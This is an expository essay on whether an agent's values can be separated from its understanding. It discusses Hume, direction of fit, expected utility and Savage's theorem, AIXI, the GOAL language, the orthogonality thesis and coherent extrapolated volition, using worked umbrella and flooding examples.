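# Whether Valuing and Understanding Can Be Separated in Agents

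## What it means to divide an agent into goals and beliefs

An agent is a system whose actions we can explain by its goals and its beliefs about the world. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants bread and believes that the bakery is on the other side. She would have no reason to cross if she lacked either the desire or the belief. Philosophers, economists and psychologists often explain action this way, and most theories of agency also treat valuing and understanding as two parts of the agent itself. Valuing is whatever in the agent determines which outcomes it steers towards, and its contents are the agent's values or goals. Understanding includes the agent's beliefs and concepts, its skill in reasoning and planning, and its world model, which is an internal structure that predicts what will happen and what would follow from each action.

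According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that beliefs and desires (or values) completely determine what an agent chooses, though this is open to dispute. Even if they do, they need not be separate parts of the agent. A cart's speed depends on two separate things, the horse and the slope of the road, but a field's area depends on its length and width, which are two measurements of the same field. An agent's actions might depend on its goals and beliefs in either way.

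### Reason, passion and the shopping list

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the division in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He was writing against a long tradition that praised people for letting reason master their passions. Hume argued that people use reason only to trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to learn from experience what causes what, and that neither moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect isn't moved by learning that one produces the other. The impulse to act comes from passion, which for Hume includes every desire and aversion, and reason only directs that impulse, which is why he called reason the "slave of the passions".

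People seem to feel reason holding their desires back. Hume argues that some desires, such as benevolence or the love of life, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason.

Hume also argued that a passion cannot be mistaken. A belief is false when it misrepresents something, but a passion doesn't represent anything, so it cannot be false. In his most notorious example, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger has made no error of reasoning. Hume allowed two exceptions, when a passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist and when it leads a person to choose means that will not work, but in both cases the fault lies in the belief. If he wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, he stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it isn't.

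This concession covers a great many ordinary wants, which, like the wish for the fruit, come and go with beliefs about what the thing is like or what it will lead to. Hume can claim that a desire is independent of belief only when a person wants something for its own sake. The claim that passions copy nothing is also hard to accept as it stands, since a wish for tea is about tea, just as a belief about tea is. If desires have objects as beliefs do, a follower of Hume needs another way to tell the two apart.

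Many philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires using a story from G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket, as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). Later philosophers called this a difference in "direction of fit". Beliefs, like the detective's list, should match the world, while desires, like the shopper's list, move us to make the world match them. Writers sort nearly every attitude on this basis, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*.

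The difference between beliefs and desires is easy to grasp but hard to state. On one version, beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit our desires, but nobody thinks the world ought to fit a murderer's desires. Mark Platts, whose version philosophers often quote, qualified the second half with the word "crudely", and Sobel and Copp point out that he did not endorse the view. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to do without the "ought". On his account, when an agent perceives that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to last and to dispose the agent to bring it about. Sobel and Copp object to his use of perception. If a perception is already the kind of state that has to match the world, Smith has assumed half of what he set out to explain. Stubborn beliefs are also a problem for the account, since a mother's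 belief in her son's honesty may outlast a good deal of evidence without becoming a desire.

Beliefs and desires may still be different, but these points mean that the shopping list example can't support the strict doctrine that grew out of Hume. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* describes that doctrine as the view that beliefs have no motivating force of their own and every action needs a separate desire.

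### The division in numbers

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives the division a mathematical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets the problem up with acts, which the agent can perform; states, which are outside its control; and outcomes, which result from the two together. A utility function U gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act A is then

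EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. In words, it is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, with the more probable outcomes counting for more. The theory's advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Most decision theorists read P as the agent's beliefs and U as its values.

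Suppose a woman about to go for a walk thinks the chance of rain is 0.3. She dislikes carrying an umbrella but dislikes getting wet much more.

| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

She takes the umbrella. If a better forecast then leads her to lower her estimate of the chance of rain to 0.2, taking the umbrella is worth 7.6 and leaving it is worth 8.0, so she leaves it. She would also leave it if her estimate stayed at 0.3 but she came to mind getting wet less, so that the 0 in the table became a 3. Taking the umbrella would still be worth 7.4, but leaving it would now be worth 7.9. A neighbour who sees her set off without the umbrella cannot tell from this choice alone whether her beliefs or her values have changed.

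An observer could find out more about how likely someone thinks rain is by selling her a ticket that pays one pound if it rains. She should pay up to 30 pence for it if she puts the chance at 0.3, but only 20 if she puts it at 0.2. This inference relies on the assumption about her values that a pound is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. In general, many different pairs of beliefs and values fit the same choices.

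The change from 0 to 3 didn't affect her ranking of the four outcomes. A utility function therefore has to record how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent. The usual way to measure the distances is with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. So the standard measure of how much a person wants something depends on how probable she thinks the lottery's outcomes are.

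### Where planning belongs

The formula leaves out most of what an agent must do to choose an act. The agent has to think of possible acts, predict where each would lead, score the results and compare them. This is planning, and it uses both predictions from the world model and scores from the values to produce an action. Hume assigned the discovery of means to reason, and most authors likewise count planning as part of understanding. A good argument for this is that the same skill can serve different ends. For example, someone who can read a railway timetable can use it to meet a person arriving by train or to avoid them.

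There are two complications. First, planning produces new goals, such as being on platform four by nine o'clock to catch a train. These direct conduct as other goals do, but they depend on beliefs. Hume observed that once a person learns that some action will not bring about what he wants, he becomes indifferent to it. The question of whether goals are separable from understanding should therefore be about the goals from which planning starts. Second, nobody can examine every possibility, and what a person wants influences where he looks. Hume describes passion as "making us cast our view on every side" for causes and effects, which gives it some part in the reasoning as well as in the impulse to act.

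### Three senses of "separable"

Much of the disagreement about this division comes from confusing three claims. An agent is *separable in description* if one function for beliefs and another for values can together represent its choices. It is *separable in mechanism* if its beliefs and values are held in distinct parts, and either can change without the other. A thermostat, if it counts as an agent, is a simple example, because turning the dial changes the target temperature without affecting the thermometer. An agent is *separable over time* if the two parts stay distinct while it learns, gains concepts and revises itself.

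An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the online essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why human preferences should be divided into beliefs and values at all. His readers debated the example of a dog that is jabbed with a hot poker as soon as it barks, and barks less afterward. One said the dog still wants to avoid pain but now believes that barking leads to it. Another said its brain may simply have weakened the connections that trigger barking. That change would make barking less likely, but it can't be clearly classified as a belief about barking or a lower value placed on it. Neither reader had measurements from a dog. If the second was right about the wiring, though, beliefs and values could still describe the behaviour well, and the dog would be separable in description but not in mechanism.

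An agent can also keep its beliefs and goals separate even though no utility function represents its choices. A car buyer might keep accurate notes on every car in one notebook and a list of what she cares about in another. When she compares cars A and B, she thinks mostly of speed and prefers B. Between B and C, she thinks mostly of safety and prefers C. Between C and A, she thinks mostly of beauty and prefers A. No utility function over the three cars can represent these choices, because A would need a higher number than C, C a higher number than B, and B a higher number than A. A defender of the theory can reply that "A, when compared with C" is a different option from "A, when compared with B". This restores an ordering, but it multiplies the options so much that almost any behaviour can be given one.

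Separability over time is the strongest requirement. *Values*, an introductory text on the theory of agents, explains that an agent's values have to refer to things in its world model. Learning can change that model so much that the old values no longer make sense in it. Suppose a villager wants above all to please the spirit of the river. This goal is distinct from her knowledge of tides and fishing, and for years she improves that knowledge without changing the goal. Then she stops believing in spirits, so her ontology, the set of concepts she uses to describe the world, no longer contains the thing she wanted to please. She may come to care for the river itself or for her ancestors' customs, or she may simply give up the goal, but a change in her understanding has forced her to reconsider what she values.

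### What sort of thing valuing is

Separability in mechanism also depends on what one takes valuing to be. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, distinguish two accounts that philosophers have mostly failed to keep apart. On the dispositional account, which they call the surface-account, to value something is just to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On the inner-state account, their layer-account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. This state ordinarily helps cause the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but do not constitute it.

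Jahn and Beck's test case is a man called Barak, who is a devoted partner to Abby until he falls into a deep depression. He no longer makes an effort when there is tension between them, her joys and troubles hardly affect him, and he gives her needs no special weight in his decisions. When asked, he sincerely says that he values the relationship. On the dispositional account he is wrong about himself, but on the inner-state account he may well be right. One might object that the depression merely masks Barak's dispositions, since they might return if a drug cured him. Jahn and Beck reply that a disposition to attend to Abby's needs differs from a disposition to attend to them when not depressed, and that Barak has lost the former. They admit that people can dispute which of these matters for valuing.

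The dispositional account makes it hard to see how values could occupy a separate part of an agent, because what a person is disposed to do also depends on what she believes. The most widely held theory of desire builds this dependence into its definition. In the formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Desires and beliefs might still be separable in description, since one can hold a person's desire fixed and ask how her conduct would vary with her beliefs. But she need not have a component inside her that is the desire.

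The inner-state account at least gives an investigator something to look for. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, for example, identifies desires with the mechanisms of reward-based learning, which in humans he locates in the brain's dopamine system. Oddly, this implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires. But valuing could be an inner state without being separate from understanding. Jahn and Beck allow that the state may be cognitive, and if valuing a thing means believing that it is good, then valuing is part of understanding.

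Writers hold four competing views of the division. The first is that goals and understanding are separate parts of an agent, and either could change while the other stayed the same. The second is that the division is only one way of describing an agent and need not correspond to any boundary inside it. The third is that valuing and understanding differ but work jointly, so neither can function without the other. The fourth, and most radical, is that one kind of state both represents how things are and moves the agent to act.

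## The view that goals and understanding are separate parts

Two bodies of work support the view that goals and understanding are separate parts of an agent. Decision theorists have proved that anyone with sufficiently orderly preferences chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities. Computer scientists have designed agents that actually store the two separately.

### Savage's theorem

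The American statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how someone who knew all of a woman's preferences, and not just whether she took her umbrella, could tell her beliefs from her values. He treated an act as a list of the outcomes it would bring in each possible state of the world, and he started from nothing but a person's preferences among such acts. Five axioms do most of the work:

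- She can compare any two acts, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, she ignores those states when choosing between the acts. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it whatever the state.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- She can divide the possible states so finely that changing an act's outcome in just one of the divisions would not reverse her preference for one act over another.

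From these and two more technical axioms, Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function fit her preferences, apart from the choice of the utility function's zero and unit. She prefers one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility.

The fourth and fifth axioms make it possible to measure her beliefs. Suppose she can win the same prize by betting on rain or on the result of five fair coin tosses, which have 32 equally likely sequences. If she would rather bet on rain than on nine of the sequences, but would rather bet on ten than on rain, her probability of rain lies between 0.28 and 0.31. More tosses narrow the range. Like the rain ticket, this method works only if the prize is worth as much to her in wet weather as in dry. An observer can then use lotteries, like the one over holidays, to measure her utilities.

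The sure-thing principle is a form of the independence condition. Wei Dai described this condition informally in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* as the requirement that what a person prefers to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what she thinks happens in the others. He illustrated it with boxes of fruit. In a version of his example, the contents of four boxes depend on a coin toss.

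| Box | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Apple |
| 2 | Orange | Orange |
| 3 | Apple | Orange |
| 4 | Orange | Apple |

Someone who enjoys surprises might prefer boxes 3 and 4 to boxes 1 and 2. Since she prefers box 3 to box 1, she would rather have an orange on tails when heads would bring an apple. But since she prefers box 4 to box 2, she would rather have an apple on tails when heads would bring an orange. So no single number can represent how much she wants an orange on tails. An agent who satisfies independence can value each state separately and then average the values, as the expected utility formula requires.

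The condition allows more preferences than it may seem to. One of Dai's readers objected that a game for one console is worth little to someone who owns a different console. Dai replied that the console and the game belong to the same possible world, and that independence only concerns worlds that exclude each other. A defender can also count a surprising orange and an expected one as different outcomes, but this has the same drawback as multiplying the car buyer's options.

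Some defenders of independence argue that people who violate it will lose money through a series of trades, each of which looks good to them. Dai thought that this kind of loss requires circular preferences, and a person can violate independence without having any. The fruit lover, for instance, can rank her four boxes from best to worst. If Dai is right, defenders need a separate argument for independence.

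Even if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, Savage's theorem shows only that its choices can be described using separate probabilities and utilities. A machine that looked up every choice in a table could satisfy the axioms, and its choices could then be described this way even though the table contains neither probabilities nor utilities.

### A planner that can take any goal

One can argue more strongly for separation by designing an agent in which the utility function is a working part. The agent keeps a record of what it has done and observed. It has hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to its actions, discards those that conflict with the record, and gives each of the rest a probability. To evaluate a plan, it predicts what would happen under each hypothesis, scores each predicted future with the utility function, and averages the scores, weighted by the hypotheses'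 probabilities. It does this for every plan, takes the first step of the plan with the highest average, records the result and starts again. A designer could replace the utility function without changing anything else.

The agent's hypotheses have to come from somewhere. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using every computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more weight, which turns the old advice to prefer simple explanations into a formula. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The prior probability of a string of data x is then

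ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that this is the probability that a universal computer would print x if someone fed it coin flips as its program. To predict the next symbol, one compares the probabilities of the possible longer strings.

If a computable process generates the data, these predictions converge on the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors, summed over an endless sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the process, plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. The method makes no reference to a goal, so it is perhaps the purest example of understanding without valuing.

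Hutter's AIXI adds a planner. At each step it looks for the policy p, a rule for what to do after any history, that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

where the sum now runs over the programs q for an environment that fit the record so far, and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q. This is the expected utility formula again, with program lengths supplying the probabilities and reward supplying the utility.

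Suppose the agent has seen the digits 0101 and must guess the next one, and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program keeps alternating, and a 14-bit program prints only 1s from here. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the agent gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. It will guess 0 if correct guesses earn reward and 1 if wrong guesses do, using the same prediction in both cases.

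In Hutter's original version, AIXI's goal in both cases is to get as much reward as possible. Reward comes from the environment along with observations, and AIXI has to learn what earns it, just as it learns other facts about the environment. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make the goal replaceable by letting the utility function score whole histories, with or without rewards. They show that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function, meaning one whose value can be determined as precisely as desired from a long enough initial part of the history.

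In their example of a utility function that fails this condition, an agent can collect a prize only once, and gets 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. It gets 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. The agent has no best policy, because it always gets more by waiting one more step but gets nothing if it waits forever.

Wyeth and Hutter also found that the utility function must assign a value to histories that break off, because some programs in the agent's beliefs stop producing output and no algorithm can exclude them all. Suppose that a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action gives 2 but each time has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the break means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The agent could instead treat the break as ignorance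 and assume that it will go on receiving the lowest possible reward, which is 1. By Wyeth and Hutter's formula, the risky policy is then worth 4/3, so it is better than playing safe. A designer who supplies a new utility function must therefore also choose how the agent treats the break.

AIXI can't be built because it is uncomputable. Hutter's bounded version considers only programs up to a length l and allows each a time t, but it still needs computing time on the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times t. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes approximations that are still impractical, though in principle they improve with more computing power and data.

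AIXI is by definition the most intelligent agent possible if intelligence is measured as Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, by averaging an agent's reward over all computable environments and giving simpler ones more weight. But it can't do well in every environment. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action leads either to constant reward or to no reward ever, and the right action in one world is the wrong one in the other. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't do well in both.

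The preprint *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* contains a related objection. Program lengths depend on which universal computer runs the programs, and by choosing that computer one can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. This is a good reason to doubt that AIXI is intelligent in an absolute sense, but a weaker reason to doubt that goals and understanding can be separated. The choice of computer determines the agent's initial beliefs, and a designer could keep the same computer while changing the utility function.

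A more serious difficulty is that AIXI learns by acting. Its predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but Hutter points out that they may not become accurate for the actions it doesn't take. Two copies with different goals would try different actions and could end up knowing different things. Their goals and beliefs would still be in separate parts, but their goals would have shaped their beliefs. AIXI also treats itself and its environment as two separate machines, so it has no model of itself.

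### Belief bases and goal bases

Programmers use a more modest version of this design. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, presents GOAL, a programming language for software agents. A GOAL agent has two databases, a belief base and a goal base, which contain sentences of the same logical language. The sentence "the agent is at home" describes how things are when it is in the belief base, and a state for the agent to bring about when it is in the goal base.

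The belief base and the goal base follow different rules. An agent's beliefs must be consistent, but its goals can conflict. It may have separate goals of being at home and being at the movies, since it can do one after the other. The commands "ins" and "del" add and remove beliefs, while "adopt" and "drop" add and remove goals. De Boer and colleagues note that in earlier agent languages, a "goal" was usually a series of actions to carry out. A goal in GOAL specifies only the result, which keeps it separate from plans as well as beliefs.

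But GOAL fails the strict test of separability in mechanism, because some changes of belief are also changes of goal. A GOAL agent cannot have as a goal something it already believes to be true. If its goal is to be at home and it comes to believe, even falsely, that it is there, the goal disappears from the goal base without any command to drop it.

The failure arises because the language uses goals to achieve something, which an agent drops once it believes it has achieved them. A utility function over whole histories doesn't change in this way. When an agent with such a function learns that it is at home, it updates its estimate of where it is but gives being at home the same score as before.

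### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea behind these designs into a general claim about possible minds. He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, those an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any point on the graph is a possible agent. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

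Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He illustrates this narrow sense with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner. Someone who thinks intelligence includes seeing what is worth wanting will find the thesis much less plausible, but will be rejecting a different claim from Bostrom's.

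Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis resembles Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, and Bostrom says Hume's doctrine can be used to support it. He also argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motivating belief, or it might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. An agent might even be built so differently from us that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires. The thesis could still hold in that case, provided that designers could build such systems to pursue any given goal.

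That last possibility shows that the orthogonality thesis differs from the view that goals and understanding are separate parts. The thesis is about which agents are possible, while the view is about how a single agent is built. Two equally intelligent machines could have opposite goals even if nobody could change either machine's goal without wrecking its intelligence, and they would still fit the thesis. It is safer to infer orthogonality from separability, because if a designer can change an agent's goal and leave its intelligence intact, then that intelligence is compatible with more than one goal.

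Armstrong uses this inference to defend the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, so he defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He considers the thesis trivially true for an agent like AIXI, which is built around a utility function, because one could substitute another function. But he accepts that many agents, including humans, do not have a utility function as a distinct part.

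Armstrong offers several arguments for these harder cases, one of which concerns threats. Someone with a gun to his head may work hard and skilfully at almost any task the gunman sets, and the gun hasn't changed his intelligence. If designers built both roles into one machine, with a simple component that sets a task and punishes failure and a clever component whose goal is to avoid punishment, the whole machine would pursue whatever goal the simple component measured.

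Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the results of different actions. A human-level agent with any goal could ask the Oracle about its options and choose the one that served the goal best. He concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that Oracles are possible. The argument is persuasive about prediction, since a forecast is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor. It is less persuasive about planning, because the human-level agent has to think of options before it can ask about them, and a superintelligent planner might think of options the agent would miss.

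### Possible agents and likely agents

Bostrom and Armstrong both limit what they claim for the thesis. Bostrom notes that even if nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, it might be very hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. Real designers will use particular methods and aim for a small range of possible goals, and he thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. We can therefore infer little from the thesis about which kinds of agents tend to come from learning or evolution, or about whether an agent's goals and understanding stay separate over time.

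Armstrong does argue against one claim about likely agents, namely that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a few goals. A designer who wanted a different goal and knew about this tendency would try hard to prevent it, so the claim is true only if nearly all such attempts would fail. He admits his argument is weaker against the more modest claim that designers couldn't give a superintelligence goals from some large categories.

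Evolution might favour some separation. One of Dai's readers argued that animals whose basic values changed with experience would soon lose the values that made them reproduce, so natural selection should keep those values fixed while beliefs change. Another replied that learning does alter values, sometimes harmfully, as when a dog gets an electric shock while trying to mate and becomes less keen on mating. As with the dog jabbed for barking, it is unclear whether the shock changes the dog's values or its beliefs.

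### The cost of generality

Even if separate parts are possible, they may be a poor way to build an agent. Beren (2023), in the blog post *Orthogonality is expensive*, describes a fully separated design with a world model, a planner and a reward function, any of which an engineer could replace. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which reward strengthens successful behaviour, instead learn which actions to take, or how much reward to expect from each situation, without planning through a world model. What they learn for one reward function may work very badly for another.

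Engineers accept this inflexibility because it saves so much computation. A planner that has ten possible actions at each step and looks ten steps ahead has ten billion sequences to consider. A trained system can produce its next action in a single calculation because it has, in effect, done its planning during training.

Specialisation can also extend to the world model. A system trained only to earn one kind of reward learns the facts that help it do so and ignores the rest, and it can't recover the missing facts if its task changes. An agent prepared for any goal would have to learn and store a vast amount of information that its present goal will never require. Beren concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that we should expect both humans and powerful artificial systems to have less than full separation.

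Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so showing that an agent would take a lot of resources to build does not refute it. The version of *Orthogonality is expensive* posted for discussion largely concedes this. It distinguishes designing an agent for any given goal from designing one agent that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs, and objects only to the second. For example, an engineer could train one system to win at chess and another to lose, and neither would need the ability to switch goals.

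The reply preserves the orthogonality thesis but gives much less support to the view that goals and understanding are separate parts of actual agents. If resources are limited and blending the two saves a lot of them, evolution or training will probably produce agents that blend them to some degree. Beren doesn't estimate the saving and leaves open how steeply the resources needed rise with generality. One reader suggested that foundation models, large systems trained on very broad data, fall in between because they can pursue any goal that is plausible given that data.

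How much separation is worthwhile also depends on how often an agent's goals change. A commuter can get by with one memorised route, but a delivery driver who gets a new address every half hour needs a map.

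## What the division is useful for

Even if real agents partly blend their goals with their understanding, treating the two as separate may be useful. People do this when they predict what someone will do, pass on what they know, correct someone's mistake or design a machine. Some of these uses require a much sharper separation than others.

### Predicting the result without the steps

*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, uses a chess example to explain what it means to believe that someone is highly intelligent. A weak player can't predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. She can only guess the move that looks best to her, and she would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. Yet she can confidently predict that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster. Her belief in his intelligence lets her predict what kind of position the game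 will end in, but not how the players will get there.

A weak chess player facing Kasparov can't predict who will win just from knowing the goal, because both players want to win. She must also believe that Kasparov is better at winning, though she needn't know what his skill consists of.

In the essay's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She can't predict which way he will turn at any junction, but she can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they started. For this, she must be right that he wants her to catch her flight, plans well enough to get her there, and knows the city.

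This kind of prediction could still work after the agent has learned a great deal. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, the blogger tsvibt (2023) considers a mind that keeps gaining ideas its observer doesn't have. The observer will soon be unable to follow its reasoning. But if she knows that it fundamentally wants only X, she partly understands it however much it grows, because it will use whatever it learns to pursue X. For example, a perfect chess program searches far more positions than anyone could follow, but we know that it will win any position that can be won and do nothing else.

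The words "nothing else" matter because a second goal can change how an agent pursues the first. A driver who wants to get his friend to the airport, but also wants to finish an argument with her, may take the long way round. As tsvibt notes, it is easier to check that a system does X than that it aims only at X. Agents with very different final goals may also start by doing the same things, such as gathering money and information, so their early behavior may not reveal which goal they have.

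An agent that can modify itself might keep its goal but change how it chooses between actions, which could alter its conduct as much as changing the goal would. In *Fundamental question* (2023), tsvibt asks what part of a mind could determine its effects on the world. Such a part would have to stay the same when the mind modified itself, be safe from being overridden by the mind's other parts, and be compact enough for someone outside the mind to specify. It could be a separate component containing a utility function, a lasting tendency, or a way of deliberating, though some minds may have no such part.

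Predicting a chess game or a car journey requires only separability in description, because a machine that looked up Kasparov's moves in a table would win as reliably as Kasparov. Predicting what a growing mind will eventually do also requires separability over time, because its goal must stay the same while its understanding changes.

A rough description of someone's beliefs and values can be enough to predict what they will do. A neighbour who sees a woman leave without her umbrella can predict that she will leave it at home again tomorrow if nothing changes, without knowing whether she thinks rain is unlikely or doesn't much mind getting wet. He needs to know which only if something changes her beliefs but not her values, or the reverse.

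### Passing on conclusions

In a comment on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai suggested that the division helps people share information. Many pairs of beliefs and values fit the same choices, so he wondered why humans have the particular pair they do. He guessed that natural selection favoured people with a common prior, meaning they assigned the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. As far as possible, their preferences would differ only because of their utilities. Someone who had gathered a lot of evidence could then tell the others her posterior, the probability she had reached, and they could adopt it without examining the evidence themselves.

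Suppose Ann and Ben both start by thinking there is a 0.2 chance that the river path is flooded. Ann talks to some walkers, looks at the water gauge and raises her estimate to 0.8. Ben has no evidence of his own, so he can adopt her estimate, which he would have reached from the same evidence.

This shortcut fails if Ben's prior was 0.5. Ann's evidence raised her odds of a flood from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. The same evidence should raise Ben's odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. He could work this out if he knew Ann's prior, but otherwise he would have to ask what she saw.

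Dai added that the listener must trust the speaker. If Ann wants the path to herself, she can gain by falsely telling Ben it is flooded, so natural selection may not have favoured believing other people's conclusions as simply as the suggestion implies. Dai offered no evidence that natural selection favoured such belief.

Ann must also keep her values out of her report. If she says only "don't bother with the path", Ben can't tell whether it is probably flooded or she hates wet boots. This use of the division relies on separability in description and requires Ann and Ben to agree on what counts as a belief and what counts as a value. If Ann's 0.8 partly reflects her dread of getting wet, Ben will overestimate the chance of a flood.

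People need to separate their beliefs from their values only for the question they are discussing. One of Dai's readers pointed out that people often take the part of a problem they can state exactly, give it to a tool that calculates probabilities, and then interpret the answer using preferences they could never write down. For instance, a weather office can publish the chance of rain and leave each reader to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

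### Correcting beliefs while keeping values

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much more ambitious use of the division in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines that a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known the facts.

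Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should start by working out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. The machine would act only where these wishes largely agreed.

Besides correcting false beliefs, the proposal considers how a person hopes to change. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

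Dai worried that Yudkowsky's proposal depends on how one divides values from beliefs, because the machine would replace people's wrong beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. One reader replied that how to divide an agent is only a matter of interpretation, since the agent behaves the same either way. Dai answered that the choice does matter for the proposal, and that if it shouldn't, this is an argument against the proposal.

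The umbrella example shows that the reader is right about prediction and Dai is right about correction. In the neighbour's first explanation, the woman puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and the utility of getting wet at 0. In the second, she puts the chance at 0.3 and the utility at 3. Suppose the true chance is 0.35, and a helper who knows this wants to do what she would choose if she knew it too.

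| | Believes 0.2, wet is worth 0 | Believes 0.3, wet is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What she does now | Leaves it (8.0 against 7.6) | Leaves it (7.9 against 7.4) |
| With her belief corrected to 0.35 | Takes it (7.3 against 6.5) | Leaves it (7.55 against 7.3) |

Both explanations fit what she has done so far. But a helper who accepts the left-hand explanation will run after her with the umbrella, while a helper who accepts the right-hand one will let her go. The rain ticket could show which helper is right only if money is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

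In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal, Loynd (2007) objected that most human goals contain layers of belief. A machine that kept removing these layers would eventually be left with biological drives that animals also have. But when someone we love dies, we grieve for their memories, hopes and beliefs, including the mistaken ones, rather than for their drives, which an identical twin might still have. So the machine would need a sharp line between the beliefs it should replace and those it should keep. Loynd doubted that anyone could draw such a line in general, although it is easy to do in a toy example like Fred's boxes.

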